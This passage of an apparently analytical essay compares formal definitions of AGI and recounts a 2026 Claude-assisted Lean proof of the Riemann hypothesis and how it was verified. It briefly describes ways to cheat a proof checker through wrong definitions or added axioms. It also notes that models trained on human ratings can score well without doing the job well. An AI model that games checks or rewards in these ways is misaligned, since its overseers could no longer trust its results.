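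With infinitely many environments, no single one has to dominate like this, but the simple ones still dominate as a group. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine almost the whole score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters, far too few to encode the rules of chess on any ordinary computer. An environment that rewarded correct proofs would have to include a program for checking them, so it would also be much longer than 100 bits. Its weight would be below 2^(−100), or about one part in 10³⁰. Surpassing every mathematician would therefore add practically nothing to an agent's universal intelligence, and the same is true of being good at medicine or law.

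Legg and Hutter could reply that an agent can get a very high score only by doing well in most simple environments and many moderately complex ones. They argue that anything able to do so would be a powerful and flexible technology. That seems right for agents near the top of the scale, but it is less useful for judging current AI systems, because many different mixtures of strengths could produce a middling score.

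Complexity in this formula is also different from difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe an enormously complex environment that is trivially easy because it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Conversely, a game with a short rulebook can take a lifetime to master. The formula gives a superhuman player no extra credit for the difficulty of what it has achieved.

### The choice of reference machine

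The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so K(μ) depends on the reference machine. Switching machines changes the complexity of every environment by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates from one machine to the other. In the example above, though, a shift of seven bits is enough to swap the complexities of the 3-bit and 10-bit environments. Without any change to the agents, the one that scored 0.001 would then score 0.125, while the generalist would still score 0.079.

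It is easy to rig a reference machine in favour of AlphaFold. Any reference machine can be altered so that the one-bit program 0 runs an environment in which the agent predicts protein shapes, and every other program works as before but needs an extra 1 at the front. The altered machine can still run everything the old one could. Protein folding now has a complexity of one bit and a weight of 1/2, while all other environments have a combined weight of at most 1/2. If AlphaFold earned the full reward, its universal intelligence would be at least 0.5, and no agent that ignored proteins could score higher.

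Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could change how agents rank. They hoped the effect would be minor for highly intelligent agents if people used only simple machines, but admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to choose the right one. Leike and Hutter (2015) went further in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, concluding that the measure is "entirely subjective". Most people would reject a machine designed around protein folding as an obvious trick, but the formula gives no reason to prefer another machine.

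Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test. The measure also has no threshold for human-level intelligence. Legg and Hutter don't know how well a person would score, and suggest that people might not score especially highly because much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses. One agent can therefore score higher than another, but the score alone doesn't show whether either is an AGI.

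### Separating generality from capability

A single score doesn't show whether an agent is moderately good at everything or brilliant at a few things. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, therefore measure capability and generality separately. Since every agent has limited resources and so must fail at some point, they define a general agent as one that succeeds at all sorts of tasks up to some level of difficulty. Generality then depends on how the agent's successes are distributed over easy and hard tasks.

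For example, suppose a test covers ten subjects, including mathematics, with one task in each subject at each of ten levels of difficulty, for 100 tasks in all.

| Agent | Share solved at levels 1–5 | Share solved at levels 6–10 | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects up to level 5 | 100% | 0% | 50 |
| Five subjects at every level | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| One subject at every level | 10% | 10% | 10 |
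| All subjects up to level 5, plus all of mathematics | 100% | 10% | 55 |

The top two agents solve the same number of tasks. The one that covers every subject is general up to level 5, and a task's difficulty predicts whether that agent will solve it. Difficulty does not predict success for the agent that covers five subjects, because it solves some of the hardest tasks and fails half of the easiest. AlphaFold resembles the agent that covers one subject.

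The last agent in the table resembles a general-purpose model that has become superhuman at mathematics. It solves every task that the agent in the first row solves and five more, so it is more capable, but it is less general because its successes no longer stop at one level of difficulty. The same improvement would leave its Level of AGI unchanged if it already passed the mathematics tasks at that level, and would raise its universal intelligence very slightly.

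A model that learns more mathematics can reasonably be called less general if generality means evenness across tasks. But this also shows that generality alone can't define AGI. An agent that solved every task at level 1 and nothing harder would be perfectly general and almost useless. A definition of AGI based on these two measures would need a minimum for each.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measures of capability and generality also avoid a problem with *g*, because they do not depend on comparing an agent with a population. Psychologists derive *g* from correlations across many people, so it makes little sense to ask how much of it one machine has.

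### Superintelligence and the choice of tasks

Legg and Hutter returned to these questions in *From AGI to ASI*, written with Genewein and colleagues. They use "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, which matches Competent AGI in the Levels. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, since current models are already superhuman in many respects and lack only generality. They reserve "artificial superintelligence" for superhuman ability across virtually all tasks and fields that people care about, and explicitly exclude AlphaFold and AlphaGo.

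Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar for superintelligence than the Levels does, which compares systems with individuals. They require a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A system that did this on one mathematical problem would still fall well short of superintelligence by their definition, because it would have to do the same in virtually every other field.

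Genewein and colleagues cite the Legg-Hutter score as the formal basis for their continuum from AGI to superintelligence, but they don't apply it literally. They suggest that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could restrict it to tasks of current and future human interest. The score would then no longer depend mostly on environments too simple to contain chess, but someone would have to decide which tasks interest people and how much each should count.

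*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that nobody can avoid such a decision. It defines AGI by nine conditions, all relative to a chosen distribution of tasks, which gives each task a probability. The breadth condition is P(Π ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ, where Π is the system's performance on a task drawn at random from the distribution, θ is the pass mark, and δ is the share of tasks it may fail. The "most tasks" rule in the Levels of AGI has the same form but doesn't specify δ.

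Majumdar also requires transfer, meaning that practice on some tasks must improve the system's performance on new ones. He includes this condition to exclude a "bag of independent skills". If a company put AlphaZero, AlphaFold and a thousand other narrow programs behind one interface, the bundle might seem broad, but it would fail the transfer condition because practice at Go would not improve its protein predictions. This is a problem for anyone who calls AlphaFold a component of AGI. A general intelligence may well need AlphaFold's ability, but combining many such abilities would not necessarily produce general intelligence.

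Majumdar's main theorem is that the same system can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. To prove it, he picks one task that the system does well and one that it does badly, and sets the pass mark between the two results. He then gives all the probability first to the good task and then to the bad one. AlphaFold, for example, would meet the breadth condition if every task were protein folding. The proof is less convincing for some of the other conditions. Two of them require that practice or access to tools improve the system's results, and limiting the system to one task doesn't ensure that either will help.

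He also argues that AGI is fragile, because arbitrarily small changes in the task distribution can make a system no longer qualify. His proof shows something weaker, since the change needed depends on how far the system's failure rate is below the allowed limit. Suppose a system may fail 5% of tasks and currently fails none. It would still qualify if 4% of the tasks were replaced by one it can't do, but not if 6% were.

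A stricter standard would require a system to do well on average under every possible distribution of tasks. Majumdar shows that the system's guaranteed result is then its performance on its worst task, because one of those distributions contains only that task. This is equivalent to the weakest-field rule, by which any jagged system does badly, and so would people. He notes that people routinely fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for machines, and concludes that human ability is also tied to a particular range of tasks.

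If AGI means abilities as broad as a person's, however, the definition covers the tasks that people do but leaves open how much each kind counts toward the total. This hardly matters for AlphaFold, because if the bar is 90%, protein folding would have to make up at least 90% of the total for AlphaFold to pass. It matters much more for a general-purpose model. Suppose the model passes every mathematical task and 85% of the others. It reaches 90% overall if mathematics makes up at least a third of the total. If mathematics makes up only 5%, the model scores just under 86%, and further progress in mathematics can't raise that score.

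## The Riemann hypothesis proof and the rise of AI in pure mathematics

In July 2025 the best AI models did about as well at mathematics as a very strong school student. Sixteen months later, a mathematician and an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis. General-purpose models made most of this progress, so mathematics is a harder case for definitions of AGI than chess or protein folding.

### From exam questions to open problems

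Models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, earning 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. A few students solved all six, so the models' result was excellent but not superhuman.

FrontierMath, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI, is much harder. Mathematicians wrote the problems in its top tier, Tier 4, to resemble research. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from different sets of problems, because Epoch corrected the test in June 2026 and kept 43 problems in Tier 4. The correction can't explain most of the rise, because it dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, whereas the best model of July 2025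 had failed at about 95% of Tier 4.

Someone already knows the answer to every question on such a test, so even a perfect score can't show that a model is better than all mathematicians. Solving open problems is better evidence. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI calls it the first somewhat famous problem that a language model has solved. In July Alpöge used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about polynomials, according to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu*.

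On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems that each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or can break down. The institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) says the problem "has apparently been settled", but ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes OpenAI's result as only a partial solution. According to Computational Complexity (2026), OpenAI put its results into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In late November mathematicians still thought the proof looked correct but had not fully vetted it, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old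 maths mystery*. By then Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced a stronger result, which nobody outside their team had yet checked.

OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, was far larger, with 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many included Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results and reports that mathematicians call the release "The Drop". On the same day, OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, had not expected to see even that in his lifetime, according to Takvim's *167 yıllık bilmeceyi Türk matematikçi çözdü! Levent Alpöge yapay zekayla tarih yazdı*.

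### What the Riemann hypothesis says

A prime number is a whole number above 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself, such as 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11. Primes become rarer as numbers grow. 25% of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only 7.8% of those up to a million.

Near a large number t, roughly one number in ln t is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Mathematicians therefore estimate the number of primes up to x by adding up (strictly, integrating) 1/ln t over all t up to x, which gives li(x). In 1896 they proved that this estimate is right on average, but they didn't know how far the true count, N(x), could differ from it.

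Bernhard Riemann had tied that question to the zeta function in 1859:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Here s is a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part and so corresponds to a point on a plane. The sum is finite only if the real part of s is above 1, but mathematicians have a standard way of extending the function to every other point except s = 1. The function's zeros, the points where ζ(s) = 0, include −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of 1/2, which puts them on one vertical line.

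The positions of the zeros determine the size of the gap between N(x) and li(x). Ignoring smaller factors, a zero with real part β makes the gap grow about as fast as x^β. When x is a trillion, x^(1/2) is a million, but a single zero with real part 3/4 would raise this to a billion. In 1976, Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the hypothesis is true, the gap is smaller than √x × ln x / (8π) for all x from 2,657 onward.

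| x | Primes up to x | Estimate li(x) | Gap | Limit if the hypothesis is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 78,498 | 78,628 | 130 | about 550 |
| 1 billion | 50,847,534 | 50,849,235 | 1,701 | about 26,000 |
| 1 trillion | 37,607,912,018 | 37,607,950,281 | 38,263 | about 1.1 million |

Examples like these can't prove the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many zeros. Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian confirmed in 2021 that trillions of them lie on the line, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains. Most mathematicians expected the hypothesis to be true, and many published results assume it.

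### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

Claude had already produced one result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version had raised a lower bound in a question closely related to the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to prove the hypothesis, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*.

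Alpöge worked on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude for about six weeks. He described the work in a four-page note, which thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes at length. The note's timeline begins on 6 October with an OpenAI announcement and ends on 16 November with a broader version of the hypothesis.

The argument derives from one by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on an analogous problem about curves. His method puts an upper limit on the number of points on a curve by constructing a polynomial that is zero many times over at each of them. For example, (x − 1)³(x − 2)³ has degree 6 and is zero three times over at x = 1 and at x = 2. If a polynomial of degree D is zero m times over at N different points, then N × m can't exceed D. So if m is high and D is modest, there can be only a few points.

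Stepanov's method was hard to transfer to the primes because mathematicians detect a polynomial's repeated zeros by differentiating it, and whole numbers have no derivative. The new proof uses divisibility instead, according to Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, whose account Root.cz summarises in *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. It constructs objects that must be highly divisible but can't be large. These requirements conflict, just as a positive whole number can't be both a multiple of 1,000 and smaller than 1,000.

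Alpöge says he chose the direction, which was to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and found the matching situation in the real problem. He credits Claude with tens of surprising steps after that and describes one. The proof uses theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, and each lift has some of the effect of a repeated zero. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him by the end and admitted that he had a limited command of some of the mathematics.

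Alpöge found the proof late on 15 November and asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce it, because the company was about to go public. He announced it on 20 November, one day after Anthropic's stock market debut. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and said the obvious cynical explanation was wrong. Doubts about the timing don't affect the proof, because anyone can download and check the files. They are a better reason to be cautious about Alpöge's account of who did what, since he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

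### What Lean checks

Alpöge published only Lean code, not an ordinary paper. He explained that a full written argument would be extremely long and that he had not yet mastered everything in it. He also mentioned a version of more than 250,000 pages, and many outlets repeated the figure. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 23 November he said he had been joking and apologised. The code does exist, with 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, and is about seven times the size of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean.

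A small program called the kernel does the checking. It accepts a step only if the step follows by fixed logical rules from the axioms or from something it has already accepted. It can check millions of lines, all equally strictly, regardless of who wrote them. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, the kernel is also older than Claude and an entirely different kind of software, so it doesn't share a language model's tendency to make plausible mistakes.

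The kernel can't check whether the theorem in the file is the one people care about. An author could define the zeta function wrongly and give a flawless proof about the wrong function, or add the hypothesis itself as an axiom, and everything would still follow. In a discussion among members of the Lean community (2025), Violeta Hernández recalled that when someone proposed an automated system for recording verified proofs, others immediately thought of many ways to cheat it. Honest mistakes happen too. CzechCrunch reports that mathematicians had recently found problems of this kind in some of OpenAI's Lean proofs.

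Alpöge's proof is less exposed to this risk because he did not write the statement of the theorem. Loeffler and Stoll had described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib more than a year earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The statement is that, for every complex number s other than 1, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. A mathematician can read this and compare it with Riemann's version in a minute, without reading any of the 17 million lines of the proof.

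### Verification so far

News reports from 20 November, including IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), correctly described the proof as unverified at the time. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, endorsed by the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, certifying that the proof has no errors and that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the statement and describes the checks behind it. The communities ran several independent checkers on an exported copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

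Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran his own checks and published the results. He compiled all 175,187 files without errors. The five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden assumption, and a comparison tool confirmed that they match the intended statements. One independent checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

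The theorems also cover the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that help to count primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. They don't cover every function to which mathematicians have extended the hypothesis, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes. On 29 November Axiom Math announced an extension to another family of functions. Its proof assumes three outside theorems, and at the end of the month checkers still had to confirm that the code states them correctly.

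On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions of the original proof, one of about 300,000 lines that is easier to read and one of about 76,000. Outside volunteers had tried to shorten the original by deleting unused code, but could remove only about 8%, and the result never compiled. Sernau expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications throughout, and then condensed it again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Claude wrote all the code and documentation under the researchers' direction, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Rubinstein finished checking the compact version the next day, and the checkers found no errors.

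A mistake would now have to have been missed by several programs from different developers, or be in a short definition that specialists have examined. James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist and Fields Medalist, was "98 or 99 percent certain" on the first day, before most of these checks, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

Understanding the proof is taking longer. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understood it yet. Rubinstein's explanation, written with help from Claude and two other AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and was still incomplete. Two other write-ups run to 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI wrote much of both, and nobody has independently reviewed either in full. Maksym Radziwiłł, a number theorist at New York University, objects that mathematics is about asking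 why, and that this proof doesn't answer that question at all. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects his and other reactions.

The Clay Institute has not recognised the proof as a solution. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行* reports that the institute has moved the hypothesis from its list of unsolved problems to one of active problems. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that it had not decided whether to award the prize, and that its rules date from "a pre-AI era". IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) still reported this position in December. The delay is not evidence of a flaw, because the proof could not have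 met the two-year condition by then.

### How far beyond people

Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, told the news agency AFP that he didn't think any human was about to find this proof. Few people expected an AI system to find one either. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, had suggested 35 days before the announcement that this would take something beyond current AI and might happen in 2050.

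Conrey's judgement is about this particular proof. On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released a draft proof of more than 900 pages that he had worked on for almost twelve years without AI. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps, but Masullo said it was not ready to submit. If his approach works, then at least one person was able to prove the hypothesis without AI, and the advantage of Alpöge and Claude was speed, since they took six weeks. The case for superhuman ability would then rest more on the whole record of 2026, in which AI systems produced important results in several branches of mathematics within months, something no mathematician has matched.

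Mathematicians also choose problems, invent concepts and explain results to each other, and AI is much less clearly ahead of people at these tasks. Alpöge chose the problem and the approach. Only one of the original 175,187 files contained any comments for human readers. Just 6.6% of the code was needed for the final argument, while the rest built tools for it, including much established theory that Mathlib lacked. AI systems have probably surpassed people at finding proofs, but the evidence doesn't show that they have done so in mathematics as a whole.

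### A person and a model together

Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Nestor Guillen of New York University thought their exchanges showed AI working "more like a tool". If they are right, it is unclear how much the proof shows about Claude's own abilities.

One way to decide is to consider what each could have done alone. Alpöge very probably could not have found this proof without Claude, since he hasn't fully mastered the mathematics in it. The nearest comparison for Claude without Alpöge is the August result. Claude was asked about the hypothesis itself, failed to settle it, and instead improved a related bound, which Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product of the request. This suggests that Alpöge's guidance mattered, but it can't show how much, because the model may have improved between August and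 November and OpenAI's October announcement had provided a new starting point.

OpenAI's Navier-Stokes work involved less human help, though people disagree about how much less. According to Port's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, while a few mathematicians coordinated them without contributing to the mathematics. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together. In 2025, the mathematician Johannes Schmitt tried to avoid such disputes by labelling every paragraph of a paper as human or AI-written. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* observes that these labels still leave out the person who wrote the prompts and selected the answers.

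How much this matters depends on what "partial AGI" means. If it means that Claude is a step towards AGI because it speeds up research, the pair's joint achievement is the right measure, since researchers will use such models in the same way. If it means that Claude has reached some degree of AGI, only Claude's own share counts. The DeepMind scale likewise excludes human work when it rates Amazon Mechanical Turk "No AI". Claude's share includes the chain of theta lifts and most of the technical work, which is more than enough for a superhuman rating at finding proofs. It doesn't include choosing the approach, which was Alpöge's contribution and which an AGI would also have to be able to do.

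### A broad system with a narrow achievement

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program, is a narrow mathematical system. Trained with a method based on AlphaZero's, it takes a statement in Lean and searches for a Lean proof. It can't read a paper or explain its proof. In 2024 it and a companion program for geometry reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into Lean.

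Claude isn't narrow in this sense. Alpöge could describe a half-formed idea in words, and Claude could reply with a suggestion, a proof or a program. The same model family then rewrote the proof, documented it and helped Rubinstein explain it. This was all work on mathematics and code, so it shows Claude is broader than AlphaProof but not that it is as broad as a person.

Alpöge also used an internal version of Claude, according to IBTimes Australia. The proof is therefore evidence of that version's mathematical ability, and scores from the versions on sale can't show how well it performs in other fields. Anthropic might have trained the internal version unusually heavily on mathematics, in which case its mathematical ability would be weaker evidence about general-purpose models as a whole.

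There is a little evidence that commercially available models can do related work. While Anthropic was shortening the proof, a programmer calling himself jychang was trying to do the same at home, using a $100 subscription and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, a model that also answers everyday questions. He said he had finished about 70% of a short version when Sernau's appeared. Nobody seems to have checked his claim, and shortening a known proof is far easier than finding one.

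## Whether mathematical ability carries over to other work

Two days after Levent Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, three prominent people in AI publicly disagreed about what it meant for other kinds of work. Mint reports that Elon Musk wrote on X, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". Alexandr Wang of Meta argued that models are now intelligent enough for nearly every field. Yann LeCun replied to Musk that a superintelligence that can't drive is a strange one.

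Musk gave the least argument of the three. He was replying to a joke by the commentator Liv Boeree about a 19th-century question that now affects the value of a trillion-dollar company. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), he didn't name the model or offer specific evidence. He went from one premise, that an AI system helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, to a conclusion about virtually every field, without arguing that ability in mathematics transfers to other fields. Wang tried to supply that argument in a post the same day.

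### Wang's argument from difficulty

Wang ranks the Riemann proof above everything else humanity has achieved "in terms of sheer intellectual might and strength", as Hindustan Times quotes him. He grew up in Los Alamos, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, and thinks many of them would call the bomb a homework problem by comparison. His argument needs four claims:

1. Intellectual difficulty is a single scale on which every field's problems have a place.
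2. The Riemann hypothesis is higher on that scale than the hardest problems in nearly every other field.
3. A system that can solve a problem at one point on the scale is intelligent enough for everything below it.
4. Current models are therefore intelligent enough for nearly every field, and they fail in some fields because they lack something else.

According to Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'*, Wang describes what is still missing as "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". He notes that OpenAI's model o3 began to do extremely well in December 2024 on the AIME, a competition for American school students. Wang considers its hardest problems more intellectually demanding than day-to-day engineering, coding or business. Over the next two years, developers gave the models the context and tools they lacked, and by his account the models nearly solved programming.

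But AI companies spent those two years training models directly on code and computer work, so the history also fits the explanation that the models learned to program mostly by practising programming, with little help from mathematics.

The single scale is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose tasks take two abilities, reasoning and judging people, each scored from 0 to 10. A proof might need 10 for reasoning and 0 for judging people, while a wage negotiation needs 4 and 6. A model with scores of 10 and 3 can find the proof but will fail at the negotiation, although the negotiation takes much less reasoning. The chatbots that advised walking to the repair shop had a similar problem with a question that almost any adult would put near the bottom of Wang's scale.

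Wang could reply that judging people is know-how, and that he meant only raw intelligence. But then "raw intelligence" means roughly what mathematics requires, which makes his conclusion nearly true by definition and much less exciting. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and most of them built or ran the plants that produced material for the bombs. If the physics was a homework problem, nearly all of the work was know-how, plumbing and experimentation, and a machine with unlimited raw intelligence in Wang's sense would still have had most of the project left to do.

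### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

A direct test of transfer is to train a model only on mathematics and then measure its other abilities. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*. They started with a survey of more than 20 publicly available models that developers had trained further for reasoning. They compared each with the model it came from, on mathematics, science questions, coding, planning and following instructions. Their transferability index is

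index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tasks) / (average relative gain in mathematics).

If a model's mathematics scores rise by 50% and its other scores rise by 10%, the index is 20, but if its other scores fall by 10% instead, it is −20. In most of the models that had become good at mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other fields.

These models differed in many ways besides their mathematical training, so Huan and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-14B further on mathematics alone, using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems itself, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The reinforcement-learning version also improved in other fields, while the fine-tuned version often lost general abilities it had started with.

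Huan and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models and found that imitation had substantially changed their internal representations and choice of words, even on unrelated tasks, while reinforcement learning had left both mostly intact. Part of reinforcement learning's advantage may therefore be that it damages the models less.

The result partly supports Wang, since practice at mathematics can improve other work. It also gives a reason to doubt that a high mathematics score is a sign of general ability. Training the same starting model on mathematics led to either broad gains or broad losses, depending on the training method, and no one could have predicted which from the mathematics scores alone.

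*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that transfer also depends on the field that receives it. The researchers assembled 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six areas. Models improved easily at mathematics, coding and science when they practised in other areas. They needed direct practice to improve meaningfully at logic puzzles, predicting what a program or process will do, and reasoning about tables. The researchers link this difference to the models' earlier training text, which contained plenty of mathematics, code and science and much less of the other three. Practice in one field seems to bring out abilities that a model has already partly acquired from that text. If so, practice in mathematics would do little to improve a model at a trade that people learn mostly by watching and doing.

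Both experiments used models far smaller than those that produced the theorems of 2026, and problems far easier than open conjectures. They also measured transfer with tests that a computer can mark. The large companies train their models on many subjects at once, so if a new model is better at both mathematics and law, outsiders can't tell whether one improvement caused the other.

### Why mathematics may be a special case

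Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and mathematics has an unusually reliable one. A program can compare a numerical answer with the correct one, or Lean can check a proof, with very little computation and no human judge. In most other work, the reward depends on someone's opinion, and a model can learn to get high ratings without doing the job well.

A checker also helps after training. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. Lean can then pick out the correct proof. Without a checker, somebody would have to choose among 5,000 plausible arguments, and a random choice would be right only about once in 1,000 times. A couple planning a wedding can't use this method, because they get one attempt and only find out on the day how good the plan was.

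The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that, as of 20 November, nobody had needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, whereas people had retracted several without one. This is a small piece of evidence on how much checking matters, but the comparison is imperfect because the results without certificates may also have been harder to formalise.

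Another advantage of mathematics is that a program can create endless practice problems by varying old ones or generating new statements to prove, much as AlphaZero produced its own practice by playing against itself. A written mathematical problem also includes nearly everything needed to solve it. The solver doesn't need a laboratory, a body or a memory of past conversations with a client.

Before 2026 these advantages seemed to apply to exams more than to research. In July 2025, after AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the mathematician Daniel Litt pointed out that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He expected obstacles including long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data, and suggested that many of these also keep AI from doing other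 jobs.

If Litt was right, success in research mathematics should mean that AI will do better in those other jobs too, because it has overcome the same obstacles. The Riemann proof is evidence that it has overcome some of them. Claude produced millions of lines of code that fit together, which takes consistency over a very long piece of work. But Lean caught the errors, and Alpöge chose the direction. The reward was also clear, since a complete proof either passes or fails. The proof therefore provides little evidence about work with unclear rewards, which is the hardest part of many jobs.

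Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, draws a narrower conclusion than Wang but is more alarmed by it. He expects the methods behind the proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", as thezvi quotes him, which he thinks includes improving AI itself. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is below weapons grade but comes from a process that could enrich it further. In his view, AI could become dangerous even if its mathematical ability doesn't carry over to every field.

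Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* arranges the sciences from deductive to inductive and predicts that AI will advance through them in that order. Theoretical computer science is next to pure mathematics on this scale because it studies abstract machines and proves theorems about them, and AI has advanced almost as fast there. By mid-November, Aaronson had reported in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026) that AI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, about problems that are hard to solve even approximately, and a conjecture on the limits of quantum computers that he and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. An AI model had also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, about how long a basic logic problem takes to solve. AI's ability has spread from one subject to another, but each of these results was a proof.

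Physics is further from pure mathematics, because physicists need experiments to choose between theories that are equally consistent. Defector mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, and failed to get a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Physicists have tried to find one for most of a century without success, so this failure is poor evidence of a weakness specific to AI.

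### Szegedy's case for mathematics as a path

Because computers can check mathematics, an AI system might learn to reason more generally by training on it. Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, argued for this approach in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Autoformalisation means translating mathematics from ordinary language into a formal language like Lean's.

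Szegedy proposed a training loop in which a system reads ordinary mathematical papers, guesses formal versions of their statements, and tries to prove them. A checker confirms the proofs that work, and the successes become training material. The system would get better at both translating and proving, and could then tackle harder papers with little human help. Translation requires understanding what authors leave unsaid, so the system would have to learn language as well as logic. Szegedy expected the skill to be useful well beyond pure mathematics, since people can describe software and much else formally.

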